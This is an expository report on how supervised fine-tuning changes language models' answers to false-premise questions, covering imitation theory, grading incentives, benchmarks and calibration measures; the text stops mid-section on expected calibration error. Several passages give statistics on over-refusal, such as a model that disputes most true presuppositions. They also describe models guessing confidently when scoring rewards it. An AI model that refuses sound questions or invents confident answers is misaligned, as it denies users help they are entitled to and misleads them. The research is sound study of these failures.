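# Hallucination induced by fine-tuning: how supervised training changes a model's answers to false-premise questions

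## False-premise questions, base models and fine-tuning

A false-premise question assumes something untrue, such as the existence of a book that nobody wrote. A language model may answer it by inventing what the user asked for. Supervised fine-tuning, usually the first step in turning a text predictor into an assistant, can make this more likely, but it can also teach a model to point out the false premise.

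In a constructed example, a user asks, "In which essay does Montaigne argue that photographs weaken the memory?" Michel de Montaigne, a real essayist, died in 1592, more than two centuries before the first photograph, so there is no such essay. A model might reply that the argument appears in "Of Pictures and Forgetting", a made-up title that resembles those of real Montaigne essays such as "Of Cannibals" and "Of Liars". It might instead reply "I don't know", or explain that Montaigne lived long before photography and cannot have written about it.

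The made-up title is an invented attribution, an unfounded statement that credits a work, quotation, discovery or claim to a person or source. It is one kind of hallucination, the usual name for a fluent statement that is false or has no basis. "I don't know" is an abstention. The reply about Montaigne's dates is a premise correction, which tells the user that the premise is false or that the thing is not known to exist. Abstaining is better than inventing, but the user may keep looking for the essay. Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021) make the same point in *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* with a question about the current monarch of France. A system that labels the question "unanswerable" is right, but the user learns more from being told that France has no monarch.

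Linguists call the assumption behind such a question a presupposition, and particular words introduce it. As Kim and colleagues explain, "which linguist invented the lightbulb" presupposes that some linguist did, so any name offered in reply accepts the error. The word "the", possessives and verbs such as "discover" can also introduce presuppositions. In the Montaigne question, "in which essay" presupposes that Montaigne argued somewhere that photographs weaken the memory. The user has not assumed that they do weaken it, so even a thoughtful reply about photographs and memory would miss the error.

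False premises also appear in requests that are not questions. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) sorts the false premises in ordinary task requests into categories that include false attributions, events, timelines and causes. One example is a request to discuss the controversy when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2019, about four years before the actual release. People can also include a false premise by mistake, and they are least likely to notice one, such as an error in an essay title, when they don't know the topic well. Yu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *CREPE*, collected false-premise questions from online forums and note that people ask them especially about unfamiliar topics.

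Still, a model should not treat every question with suspicion. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) stresses that most real questions rest on true premises. A model that disputes a true premise also fails. This report uses "over-refusal" to mean abstaining on a sound question that the model could answer, or rejecting its premise. A good correction need not be blunt. Under the grading instructions in *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), a reply gets credit if it corrects the false assumption, rejects it or suitably reframes the question, and gets none if it carries on as if the assumption were true.

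### What a base model does with the question

A base model is a language model that has been trained only to predict text, not yet to act as an assistant. Its developers feed it vast numbers of web pages, books, computer code and academic papers, and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gives a higher probability to the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To produce text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) call the result a completion machine in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*. Barolo (2026) writes in *From Tokens To Agents* that a base model treats an instruction as text to complete and not as a command to carry out.

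Several kinds of text could reasonably follow the Montaigne question. On a quiz sheet, the next text would probably be another question, and in an exam paper it might be four titles marked A to D. On a students' forum, it might be a confident wrong answer or a correction from somebody who has read the essays. A base model spreads its probability among these continuations, so running the same prompt several times can produce different kinds of reply. The model may go along with the premise, but it does not consistently answer as an assistant would.

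Denials are also likely to be scarce in the text the model learned from because, as Kim and colleagues observe, writers seldom state negative facts. For example, many pages describe what Montaigne wrote about, but hardly any would mention that he did not write about photographs.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3, an early base model from OpenAI, why it is important to eat socks after meditating. GPT-3 continued with a question about what one can learn from socks, an answer about tasting enlightenment, and another question and answer in the same vein, none of which disputed the premise. They chose the prompt to show a mistake and had not set GPT-3 up to answer questions, so the example illustrates how a base model continues text but not how often it would go wrong.

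A developer can easily put a false-premise question to a base model by writing the opening of a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant, giving the question to the user, and letting the model write the assistant's reply. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a proposal from the AI company Anthropic, describes base models as having learned to simulate many characters, from which later training draws out and refines one, the Assistant. The company's shorter account, also called the *persona selection model*, adds that a base model can already serve as a rudimentary assistant, though purely through roleplay. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) likewise traces the later Assistant mainly to helpful human characters already present in base models. On this view, the reply to the Montaigne question depends partly on which character the surrounding text suggests. A reference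 librarian would probably correct the user, whereas a student bluffing through an oral exam would supply a title.

Prompt format complicates any comparison between an assistant and a base model. Assistants receive their prompts in a chat template, a fixed layout with markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. Base models have no such template, as *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) points out, so a researcher has to give them plain text. Unless the researcher matches the wording, a difference between the two models may be partly due to the layout.

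Recent base models have also been trained on assistant-style text. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) deliberately included instructions with answers, and worked-out chains of reasoning, in the later part of base-model training for Olmo 3, a family of models whose training data are public. They removed the chat markers and joined the messages with blank lines. The training task was still to predict text, so "base model" remains the right name, but the training data included a great many questions followed directly by helpful answers. A comparison that starts from such a model will miss any effects this earlier training already had.

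### What supervised fine-tuning does

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training in which the model learns to reproduce example answers to prompts. A person or another model writes each example answer, called a demonstration. For InstructGPT, the assistant models that OpenAI built from GPT-3, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and assembled roughly 13,000 prompts for this stage. According to Barolo, current developers often use millions of examples and mix human writing with synthetic text.

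Suppose the prompt is a question with no false premise, "Who wrote 'Of Cannibals'?", and the demonstration is "Michel de Montaigne wrote it." The training software joins the two into one sequence. At each position in the answer, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, given the prompt and the preceding part of the demonstration. The software then computes a penalty, called the loss, which is larger when the model gave a lower probability to the token in the demonstration. Finally, it adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss and moves on to the next batch of examples.

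Barolo notes that developers use the same loss to train the base model. Fine-tuning applies it to different text, and usually to only part of that text. The report on *Command A* (2025), a model for business use, describes the common practice of masking the prompt, which means leaving its tokens out of the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the model should learn to write the assistant's response, and that training it to predict the user's question wastes effort and may lead it to memorise prompts.

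Because the prompt is masked, SFT trains the model only on the response and does not teach it to reproduce a false premise in the user's question. But if almost every demonstration simply answers what the user asked, the model gets little practice in disputing a question. Ouyang and colleagues similarly suspected that InstructGPT sometimes went along with false premises because few of its training prompts contained any. They thought that deliberately collecting such prompts could greatly reduce the problem.

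The loss also does not measure truth. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) explains that the target at each position puts all the probability on the demonstrated token. Probability that the model gives to a harmless synonym therefore raises the loss as much as the same probability given to a falsehood. If the demonstration names an essay, an opening that leads to "I don't know" is penalized like any other departure from the target, even if the model has no way to work out the name. The argument from imitation starts from this point, and the essay *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* frames it in terms of a demonstrator who may know more than the model.

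SFT can also affect a model's knowledge, as well as the way it answers. Standard SFT updates all the weights, which also hold the model's parametric knowledge (the facts it can produce without looking anything up). To limit changes to that knowledge, the *Command A* team sometimes mixed in a small share of the original training text or added a penalty for moving the weights far from their starting values. Other developers, as Barolo describes, leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of added ones.

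An instruction-tuned model is a base model that has been trained to follow requests. Many developers start this training with SFT, then add preference training, in which the model learns to favour whichever of two or more whole answers a judge preferred, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and is adjusted based on the score each one receives. Ettinger and colleagues, for instance, trained their models with SFT, then preference training, then reinforcement learning that included tasks with checkable answers.

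### Three failures behind one wrong answer

Suppose an instruction-tuned model credits Montaigne with "Of Pictures and Forgetting", an essay he did not write. The reply alone does not show why the model made this error. It may have accepted the false premise even though it could have produced the facts that refute it, it may have lost those facts during fine-tuning, or it may have given a poor guess with near certainty. Writers on hallucination often fail to distinguish these explanations, which makes the evidence hard to interpret.

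A model's acceptance of a false premise is easiest to see when the model can give the correct information if asked directly. *DecoPrompt* (Xu and Ma, 2024) gives an example from a chat version of Meta's Llama 2. Asked who wrote the novel *Time and Again*, the model correctly named Jack Finney. When the prompt instead stated that the actress Monica Barbaro had written the book and asked for more information, the model described the novel as Barbaro's and supplied a plot. A lack of information about the author cannot explain the second answer. The equivalent check for the Montaigne example would be to ask, in separate conversations, when Montaigne lived and when photography began.

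Showing that a model has lost a fact requires running the same test before and after fine-tuning. If the base model could complete "Montaigne died in the year" correctly and the fine-tuned model cannot, something has been lost, whether or not anyone asks a false-premise question. The loss may not be permanent, since a different wording sometimes still elicits the fact. A model that has lost a fact might also abstain instead of hallucinating, which would make it less useful.

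Misplaced confidence is a failure of calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard comparison with a weather forecaster. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rains about 70 per cent of the time. Likewise, about 70 per cent of the answers to which a calibrated model assigns 70 per cent confidence should be correct. A single answer cannot show whether a model is calibrated. A calibration regression is a worsening of calibration after training, and detecting one also requires running the same test before and after.

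A perfectly calibrated model can still give wrong answers. For example, a model that is 60 per cent confident in every answer and right on six questions in ten is perfectly calibrated, but it gets the other four wrong. A model's apparent confidence also depends on whether one looks at the probabilities it computes or the wording of its reply. It may give an essay title a low probability and still state it without hedging, because the fine-tuning demonstrations are worded that way.

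*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that wrong answers do not always come from random guessing and that a model can be confident but wrong. Some detection methods work by asking a model the same question several times and checking whether its answers disagree. These methods would miss the error if the model named the same nonexistent essay every time.

### What fine-tuning adds or removes

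Base models hallucinate too. Kalai and colleagues argue that they would do so even if their training text contained no errors. They give the example of birthdays, which follow no pattern. A model fitted to ordinary text can learn what a birthday looks like even if its training text included a particular person's birthday only once or not at all, and it will tend to produce a plausible date. Essay titles present a similar difficulty. A model can easily pick up the "Of" at the front of Montaigne's titles, but it has to learn the actual list of his essays item by item.

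An invented title from an instruction-tuned model is weak evidence that fine-tuning caused the invention, since the base model might have invented one as well. A better test compares the two models on the same question, with the format matched as closely as possible. Demonstrations that always answer may make inventions more frequent, while demonstrations that correct false premises may make them rarer. Fine-tuning might also leave the guess as likely as before but make it sound more certain. Kalai and colleagues do not regard hallucination as inevitable after the base stage, because a system that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate, although it would be of little use to most people.

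## Theory: why copying demonstrations can teach a model to invent

People who write demonstrations often know things that the model does not. An annotator asked about an essay can look up its title in the book. The model is trained only on the question and the title, so it learns to produce an answer but not to check it first. Leo Gao and John Schulman have each argued that this gap in knowledge teaches models to guess.

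### Acting on information the model never had

Behaviour cloning means training a system to imitate recorded human behaviour, and SFT is behaviour cloning applied to text. The first example in Gao's 2021 essay *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* is a person with plenty of common sense, who seldom needs to ask common-sense questions. A model that copies this person will produce these questions just as seldom, even if it has much less knowledge. It has to guess what the person knew, and it then acts on its guesses as confidently as if they were facts it had observed.

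Gao supports the argument with a standard identity from probability theory:

P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h)

Here x is a possible response, and h is one possibility for what the demonstrator knew and the model doesn't. P(h) is the probability the model gives to h, and P(x | h) is the probability that a demonstrator who knew h would write x. Σₕ means adding up the product of these two probabilities over every possible h. The total, P(x), is how often a perfect imitator without the demonstrator's information would write x. All these probabilities also depend on the prompt, which the formula leaves out.

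Suppose a user asks who translated an old edition of Montaigne. The demonstrators always had the book and always named the translator. The model can narrow the field to three people, A, B and C, with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. A demonstrator writes "A" only if A is the translator, so the model gives the answer "A" with probability 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.3 for "B" and 0.2 for "C". No demonstrator ever writes "I don't know", so that reply has a probability of zero. The model will be right 38 per cent of the time if the software draws answers in proportion to their probabilities (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), or 50 per cent if it always picks the most likely one. In both cases, the reply sounds as certain as the demonstrator's.

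Gao points out that drawing a response from P(x) is equivalent to drawing an h at random and then responding as if one had observed it. This equivalence describes the model's outputs and does not show that the model goes through those two steps internally.

The probabilities in the translator example are well calibrated, because the model gives A a 50 per cent chance and A is right half the time. A calibration test based only on the computed probabilities could therefore miss the problem Gao describes, which is the confident wording.

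Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, use the same kind of sum to show how one guess can lead to further errors. In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model that imitates the expert without this information can only choose at random. In the expert's records, the choice of box always reveals where the prize is. If the model treats its own choice as the same kind of evidence, it assigns a probability of one to finding the prize, although the real chance is one half.

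Something similar could happen with an invented essay. Once the model has written a title, the most likely continuation is what an expert would write after naming a real essay, such as a summary of its argument. Ortega and colleagues propose treating the model's own output as an intervention, meaning something the model did rather than evidence about the world. In the box example, this keeps the probability of each location at one half. They also note that the problem shrinks when the prompt contains enough detail to reveal the hidden information.

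Gao thinks it is impractical to put everything the demonstrator knows into the prompt, because people leave so much unstated and the model gives no sign when something is missing. A model with more information than its demonstrator may also learn to give worse answers than it could. A difference in reasoning ability has the same effect as a difference in information. Gao's example is someone so good at mental arithmetic that they rarely use a calculator. A model that copies this habit will use the calculator too little if its arithmetic is worse. Likewise, a demonstrator may immediately see that Montaigne lived before photography, while a model that has both dates may fail to compare them.

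### Training on answers the model does not know

Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, discussed the problem in a public lecture at Berkeley in April 2023, which Berkeley News later released as the episode *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, Schulman described a model's knowledge as a graph of linked facts and fine-tuning as learning a function that works on this graph. If a demonstration gives "Sci-Fi" as the genre of *Star Wars* and the base model already has this fact, SFT teaches it to report what it knows. But if a demonstration correctly gives *Solo* as the title of the Han Solo spin-off film and the base model lacks that fact, SFT teaches it to answer when it does not know.

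Schulman argued that demonstrations can also teach a model to withhold information it has. The Decoder attributes this to training with incorrect answers. The clearest example would be a demonstration that uses "I don't know" as the answer to a question the model could have answered. Annotators can't easily avoid either mistake, because they usually don't know which facts the model has learned. Using another model to write the demonstrations does not solve this. Schulman predicted that a smaller model trained on ChatGPT's answers would learn to follow instructions but also hallucinate more, because it has less knowledge than ChatGPT.

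Schulman divided hallucinations into wrong guesses and "pattern completion", which includes accepting a premise without question, failing to express uncertainty and continuing an earlier mistake. Schulman recommended including demonstrations that challenge premises, admit errors and express doubt. Schulman held that SFT could then teach the model what such replies look like but not when to use them, and looked to reinforcement learning to teach that.

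Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested a closely related idea on a base version of Llama 2. They first measured how unfamiliar each trivia question was by drawing 12 answers from the base model and counting the wrong ones. They then fine-tuned three copies:

- One copy learned from the correct answer to every question.
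- Another learned from correct answers to familiar questions and "I don't know" for unfamiliar ones.
- The last copy learned from the same number of "I don't know" replies, but placed at random.

On new questions, the copy trained only on correct answers made more errors as the questions became less familiar. The copy trained with matched "I don't know" replies abstained more often instead. The copy trained with random "I don't know" replies also abstained, but no more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones.

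The result for random placement agrees with Schulman, because that model learned the phrase but not when to use it. The result for matched placement suggests that Schulman's claim is too strong, because that model learned from SFT alone when to abstain. Kang and colleagues could teach it this because they checked what the model knew before writing the labels, which ordinary annotators do not do. The limit therefore seems to lie more in how developers choose demonstrations than in SFT itself.

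Kang and colleagues describe a model's answers to unfamiliar questions as a kind of blind guess. The model has trouble learning the individual answers to such questions during fine-tuning, but it can still reduce its loss by learning what those answers tend to look like. In a multiple-choice experiment, they fine-tuned a model on data in which the answer to an unfamiliar question was B half the time and C the other half. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C. When they instead spread the answers to unfamiliar questions evenly over all four letters, the predictions moved towards an even spread over all four. By this reasoning, a model that has seen only titles in reply to unfamiliar questions about essays would tend to answer other such questions with a title.

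### A worked example with 1,000 demonstrations

We can also use Gao's formula to work out what a few premise corrections in the training data might achieve. Suppose 20 of 1,000 demonstrations correct a false premise and the other 980 answer questions without one.

The first case is a model that cannot tell false premises from sound ones. The hidden information is whether the premise is false, and the model has to give this a probability of 2 per cent for every prompt. The demonstrators correct every false premise and no sound one, so P(correction) = 1 × 0.02 + 0 × 0.98 = 0.02. The model learns to correct 2 per cent of all prompts, whether or not their premises are false, so it accepts 98 per cent of false premises. On the same 1,000 prompts, it would make 20 corrections on average, as many as the demonstrators made, but an average of 19.6 of them would dispute a sound question.

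A model that recognises half of the false premises, and never mistakes a sound premise for a false one, learns to correct the 10 false premises it recognises. The other 10 and the 980 sound ones look the same to it, so it learns to give a correction on 10 of every 990 such prompts, or about 1 per cent. In total, it corrects 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1.01 ≈ 50.5 per cent of false premises.

| False premises the model recognises | False premises it corrects | Sound premises it wrongly disputes |
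|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% |
| Half | 50.5% | 1% |
| All | 100% | 0% |

Adding more corrections does little good if the model cannot tell false premises from sound ones. If 200 of the 1,000 demonstrations were corrections, such a model would correct 20 per cent of false premises but also dispute 20 per cent of sound ones, which is serious over-refusal.

These figures assume that the model reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly and that the software draws replies in proportion to their probabilities, so they are not forecasts. If the software always chose the most likely reply, the model with no recognition would never correct anything, and the model that recognises half would correct exactly half. Real models also have habits from base training, which includes some text where people correct each other. Twenty good examples might be enough to teach a model to act on a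 distinction it could already make.

### Rare facts and right-or-wrong grading

Gao and Schulman try to explain why SFT would teach a model to guess. Kalai and colleagues (2025) explain why many of a base model's guesses are wrong, and why later training often fails to stop the guessing.

Their proof relates producing true statements to the task of telling true statements from false ones. Imagine a collection in which half the statements are true and half are random but plausible falsehoods. A language model can sort them if one accepts each statement to which it gives a high enough probability. The cut-off is the probability each falsehood would get if all the falsehoods shared the total equally. Kalai and colleagues prove that

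error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ

where the error rate is how often the model produces a falsehood, the sorting error is the share of statements it puts on the wrong side, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures miscalibration. The last two terms are small for a calibrated model when wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones. If the model can sort statements on some subject no better than chance, its sorting error is one half, and nearly everything it states on that subject will be false.

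Birthdays are the clearest case, and the paper derives a simpler estimate for facts of this kind. The base model's hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of these facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20 per cent of all birthdays. The estimate builds on Alan Turing's method of using the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. For example, a birdwatcher who has seen most of the species on their list only once has probably missed many others.

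The usual training loss encourages calibration, because if the model gave too much probability to a group of statements, lowering that probability would reduce the loss. But for an unfamiliar birthday, a calibrated model spreads its probability over many dates, all but one of them wrong. Always writing "I don't know" would avoid wrong dates but would match the training text poorly, since people often state birthdays.

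The theory fits invented book titles less well. A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges that people usually mention a publication many times, for instance on personal web pages and in reference lists. Few publications should therefore appear only once in the training data, yet models have often invented references. The paper suggests that a neural network may be a less reliable store of titles than a database. Questions about nonexistent essays differ in another way, because there is no correct title for the model to have seen.

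Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after base training largely because of how developers grade them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave partial credit at most.

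The 2026 paper illustrates the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The o4-mini model answered nearly every question and got 20.6 per cent right and 76.8 per cent wrong. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2 per cent of the questions and got 16.0 per cent right and 20.8 per cent wrong. o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors.

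As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives 2, which the 2026 version corrects.) A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 points, which is positive only if p is above 0.75. Answering at 80 per cent confidence gains 0.2 points on average, but answering at 70 per cent loses 0.2, so in that case the model should abstain.

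The rule also applies to a doubtful premise. Suppose a model gives a 60 per cent chance that an essay exists and a 30 per cent chance that its best guess at the title is correct, and the grader counts a justified premise correction as a right answer. With a penalty of 3, giving the title has an expected score of 0.3 − 3 × 0.7 = −1.8, and denying that the essay exists has 0.4 − 3 × 0.6 = −1.4. "I don't know" is the best choice because it scores zero. Under right-or-wrong grading, the correction is the best choice, with an expected score of 0.4 against 0.3 for the title and zero for abstaining. Right-or-wrong grading can therefore favour premise corrections, but it discourages them when the benchmark contains only sound questions, because a correction then never earns a point.

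Stating the penalty does not guarantee that a model will act on it. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the SimpleQA questions with stated thresholds. At the thresholds equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question.

Training with penalties can have more effect. In a reinforcement learning experiment, Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one. When they also deducted 3 points for abstaining, the model guessed more often as questions became less familiar. When abstaining scored 0, answering raised the expected score only above 60 per cent confidence, and the model instead abstained more often as questions became less familiar. SFT uses no such scores, so benchmark grading can influence it only indirectly, through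 the demonstrations and models that developers choose to keep.

### Testing the arguments

These arguments differ in whether they require a model to recognise what it does not know. Gao's does not, because the model can imitate a confident expert either way. Schulman's depends on the model having some internal sign of whether it knows an answer. Without one, the model could not distinguish the *Star Wars* demonstration from the *Solo* one, and both would teach it to answer every question. Schulman thought models could tell whether they know an answer, at least for simple questions, and Kalai and colleagues cite research that finds signs of uncertainty in models' internal activity.

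But a model that can detect unfamiliar questions may still miss a false premise. Kang and colleagues' trivia questions all had real answers. A question about a nonexistent Montaigne essay concerns a famous author, and much of it may be familiar. To correct the premise, the model has to detect that the dates conflict or that the title is missing from a list it has learned well. A model trained to abstain on obscure questions might not do either.

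A lack of knowledge also cannot explain every error. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave models descriptions that broadly fitted two similar scientists, followed by a fact that ruled one of them out. Across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 per cent when the only answer options were the names. Models made many errors even when they correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to strong associations, such as the one between relativity and Einstein, which can outweigh a statement that the person described did not formulate the theory. Differences in reasoning ability, which Gao raises, could explain some of these cases, but the rarity of facts cannot. Because the study did not compare the models with their base versions, it does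 not show whether SFT made the errors more or less common.

It would count against Schulman's account if training on unknown facts produced no more guessing than training on an equal number of known ones. The comparison has to use questions the model could never answer, because SFT can also damage knowledge the model already had. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested the imitation account against interference between facts and found that interference was a main cause of the damage to existing knowledge.

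For false premises, the first step is to measure how many the model can recognise when asked directly. If it recognises nearly all of them, was trained on many suitable corrections and still invents titles, poor recognition is not the cause. If the base model accepts the same premises equally often in a matched format, SFT has not made the problem worse, regardless of what the demonstrators knew.

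## How false-premise errors and calibration are measured

To test whether a model accepts false premises, researchers need questions with premises they know are false, and similar questions with sound premises to catch over-refusal. They can collect such questions, write them, or build them around invented names. The choice affects what a score means, because a model that rejects a question about an invented animal may still accept a subtly false premise about physics.

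### Collected and written questions

The questions in CREPE come from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Yu and colleagues labelled about 8,400 of them and found false presuppositions in roughly a quarter. One user asked how anything can happen if every action has an equal and opposite reaction, wrongly assuming that both forces act on the same object. Annotators used the most upvoted comment to decide whether a presupposition was false. Two people labelled each question, and a third settled any disagreement.

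Questions from real users are hard to label. On CREPE, people who could search the web but not see the top comment scored 70.9 out of 100, while those who could see it scored 85.1. Always answering "no false presupposition" would score 42.9. More than 40 per cent of the errors that Yu and colleagues examined came from genuine disagreement, for instance over whether the user had made the assumption. CREPE also contains few questions like the Montaigne one. In a sample of 50 false presuppositions, only 6 per cent concerned the existence of something, while most concerned mistaken facts, properties or causes.

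For *Won't Get Fooled Again* (2023), Hu, Luo and colleagues instead asked 20 annotators to write questions with obvious errors, such as "When did Zuckerberg start Google?" Their dataset, FalseQA, has 2,365 false-premise questions covering eight types of error. The annotators then changed as few words as possible to make each premise true. In a request for software developed by Edison, for example, they replaced Edison with Bill Gates. This pairing makes it harder for a model to succeed just by recognising the style of a trick question.

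The false premises in FalseQA are obvious, so missing knowledge is unlikely to explain most failures. In a pilot, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 said that tiger eggs are larger than chicken eggs, but correctly answered "no" when asked whether tigers lay eggs.

However, questions with obvious errors may no longer distinguish between current models. *MultiHoax* (2025) notes that recent models handle the older, simpler questions easily, and offers questions that require a model to connect several facts. Other researchers have moved to specialist requests. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) contains 270 handwritten templates for programming tasks, each with a note explaining why the task is impossible. In one, the model is asked for code that uses "serde_ultra", a nonexistent package named after a real one, serde, and it fails if its reply imports the package.

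### Invented names and terms

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*, combined FalseQA with two sets of their own to make UnknownBench. For the NEC (non-existent concepts) set, they put invented animals, foods, medicines and other things into question templates. This gave 2,078 questions, and another 2,072 about real things served as controls. For RefuNQ, they took 3,000 real search queries and replaced a random noun in each with an invented word. A chat version of Llama 2 answered seven when asked how many goals Ronaldo scored "in his Skewintenk". Random swaps can produce garbled questions, so it may be reasonable for a model to treat the strange word as a typing error.

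HypoTermQA questions combine an invented term with a real one. Leading models scored between 3 and 11 per cent when Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel introduced the benchmark in *HypoTermQA* (2024). The two researchers had checked the invented terms with only one search engine. For HypoTermQA-Enhanced, described in *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models* (2026), they searched for all 909 terms on Google, Bing and Brave, and in Dolma, a large public collection of training text, and also tried different word orders and hyphenation. Only 676 terms passed these checks, so about a quarter of the original terms had been unsafe to treat as nonexistent.

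Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, then wrote new questions, giving 16,956 across 20 topics. Its instructions were to put the invented term near the end and not to make it the focus. One question asks how bad publicity affects a company's reputation "in the midst of an information cascade flux". To pass, a reply has to meet three conditions:

- It mentions both the real term and the invented one.
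- It acknowledges that the invented term does not exist or is unknown.
- It does not deny that the real term exists.

Scores for 15 models ranged from 0.32 per cent for Google's very small Gemma 3 1B to 20.66 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B. Size alone did not determine the order, since DeepSeek's R1 is larger than Llama 3.1 405B but scored lower.

A reply can fail without inventing anything, so the failure rates of 80 to 99 per cent implied by these low scores are not rates of invention. For example, a reply that discusses publicity and ignores "information cascade flux" fails, even though it says nothing false about the term. Economists also use the phrase "information cascade", so a model could reasonably read the longer phrase as a loose description. The top scorer may also have had an advantage because it wrote the questions. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing a model before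 and after training than for estimating how often it invents things.

*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) is a newer, much larger set that tests several ways of asking. Jung and Gonen made more than 60,000 names, such as "Battle for Wagner" and "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", by recombining parts of real ones. They discarded any name that appeared in Dolma, a text collection that ends in 2023. The remaining names are unlikely to refer to real things, but some might, especially things named later.

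PhantomBench includes both direct questions about whether an invented entity exists and questions that presuppose it does. Six widely used models failed to abstain on an average of 16.2 per cent of the direct questions, but on 33.4 per cent of questions about what the name means. The gap was far wider for GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. At its low reasoning setting, it failed on 4.7 per cent of invented entities when asked whether they existed and on 80.4 per cent when asked about a place, such as where an event happened. A model like this can often recognise that a name is unfamiliar, but it usually answers anyway when the question assumes the entity exists.

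*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets, which together contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. False premises are one of six categories, which also include missing details and outdated information, so a model's overall score can improve while it gets worse at false premises. Both "I don't know" and a premise correction count as abstentions, so the score does not show which one the model gave.

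### Recall, precision and over-refusal

Suppose a test has 100 questions with false premises and 100 with sound ones. A model rejects 57 of the false premises and 12 of the sound ones. Three measures describe the result:

- **Recall** is the share of false premises that the model rejects: 57/100 = 57 per cent.
- **Precision** is the share of its rejections that are justified: 57/(57 + 12) ≈ 83 per cent.
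- **The over-refusal rate** is the share of sound questions that it rejects: 12/100 = 12 per cent.

Recall alone favours a model that disputes everything. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* describes a test in which Qwen2.5-7B checked presuppositions from questions about cancer, with a full set of reference passages. The model rejected all 100 false presuppositions but accepted only 8 of the 116 true ones.

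Precision depends on how common false premises are in the test. In the same paper, about 13 of 100 labelled questions from real chats contained false presuppositions. At that rate, 1,000 questions would include 130 false premises and 870 sound ones. The model in the example would reject about 74 of the false premises and 104 of the sound ones, so its precision would fall from 83 to about 42 per cent even though its recall and over-refusal rate had not changed. Precision figures from two tests are comparable only if the tests contain similar shares of false premises.

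The relative weight given to false-premise and sound questions affects which method looks best. One study scored replies to both kinds of question from 1 to 5, then weighted false-premise questions at 0.13 and sound ones at 0.87. With these weights, simply asking the model to answer scored higher than methods designed to catch false premises, because those methods disputed too many sound questions.

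Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel divide over-refusals on questions about real terms into direct refusals, which state that the model lacks information, and silent refusals, which never mention the terms. A search for phrases such as "I don't know" would miss the silent ones.

### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Measuring calibration requires knowing how confident the model was in each answer and whether the answer was right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that researchers can estimate confidence from the model's probabilities, judge it from the model's tone, or ask the model to state it. These methods can give different results, so researchers should report which one they used.

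Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy in groups of answers. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

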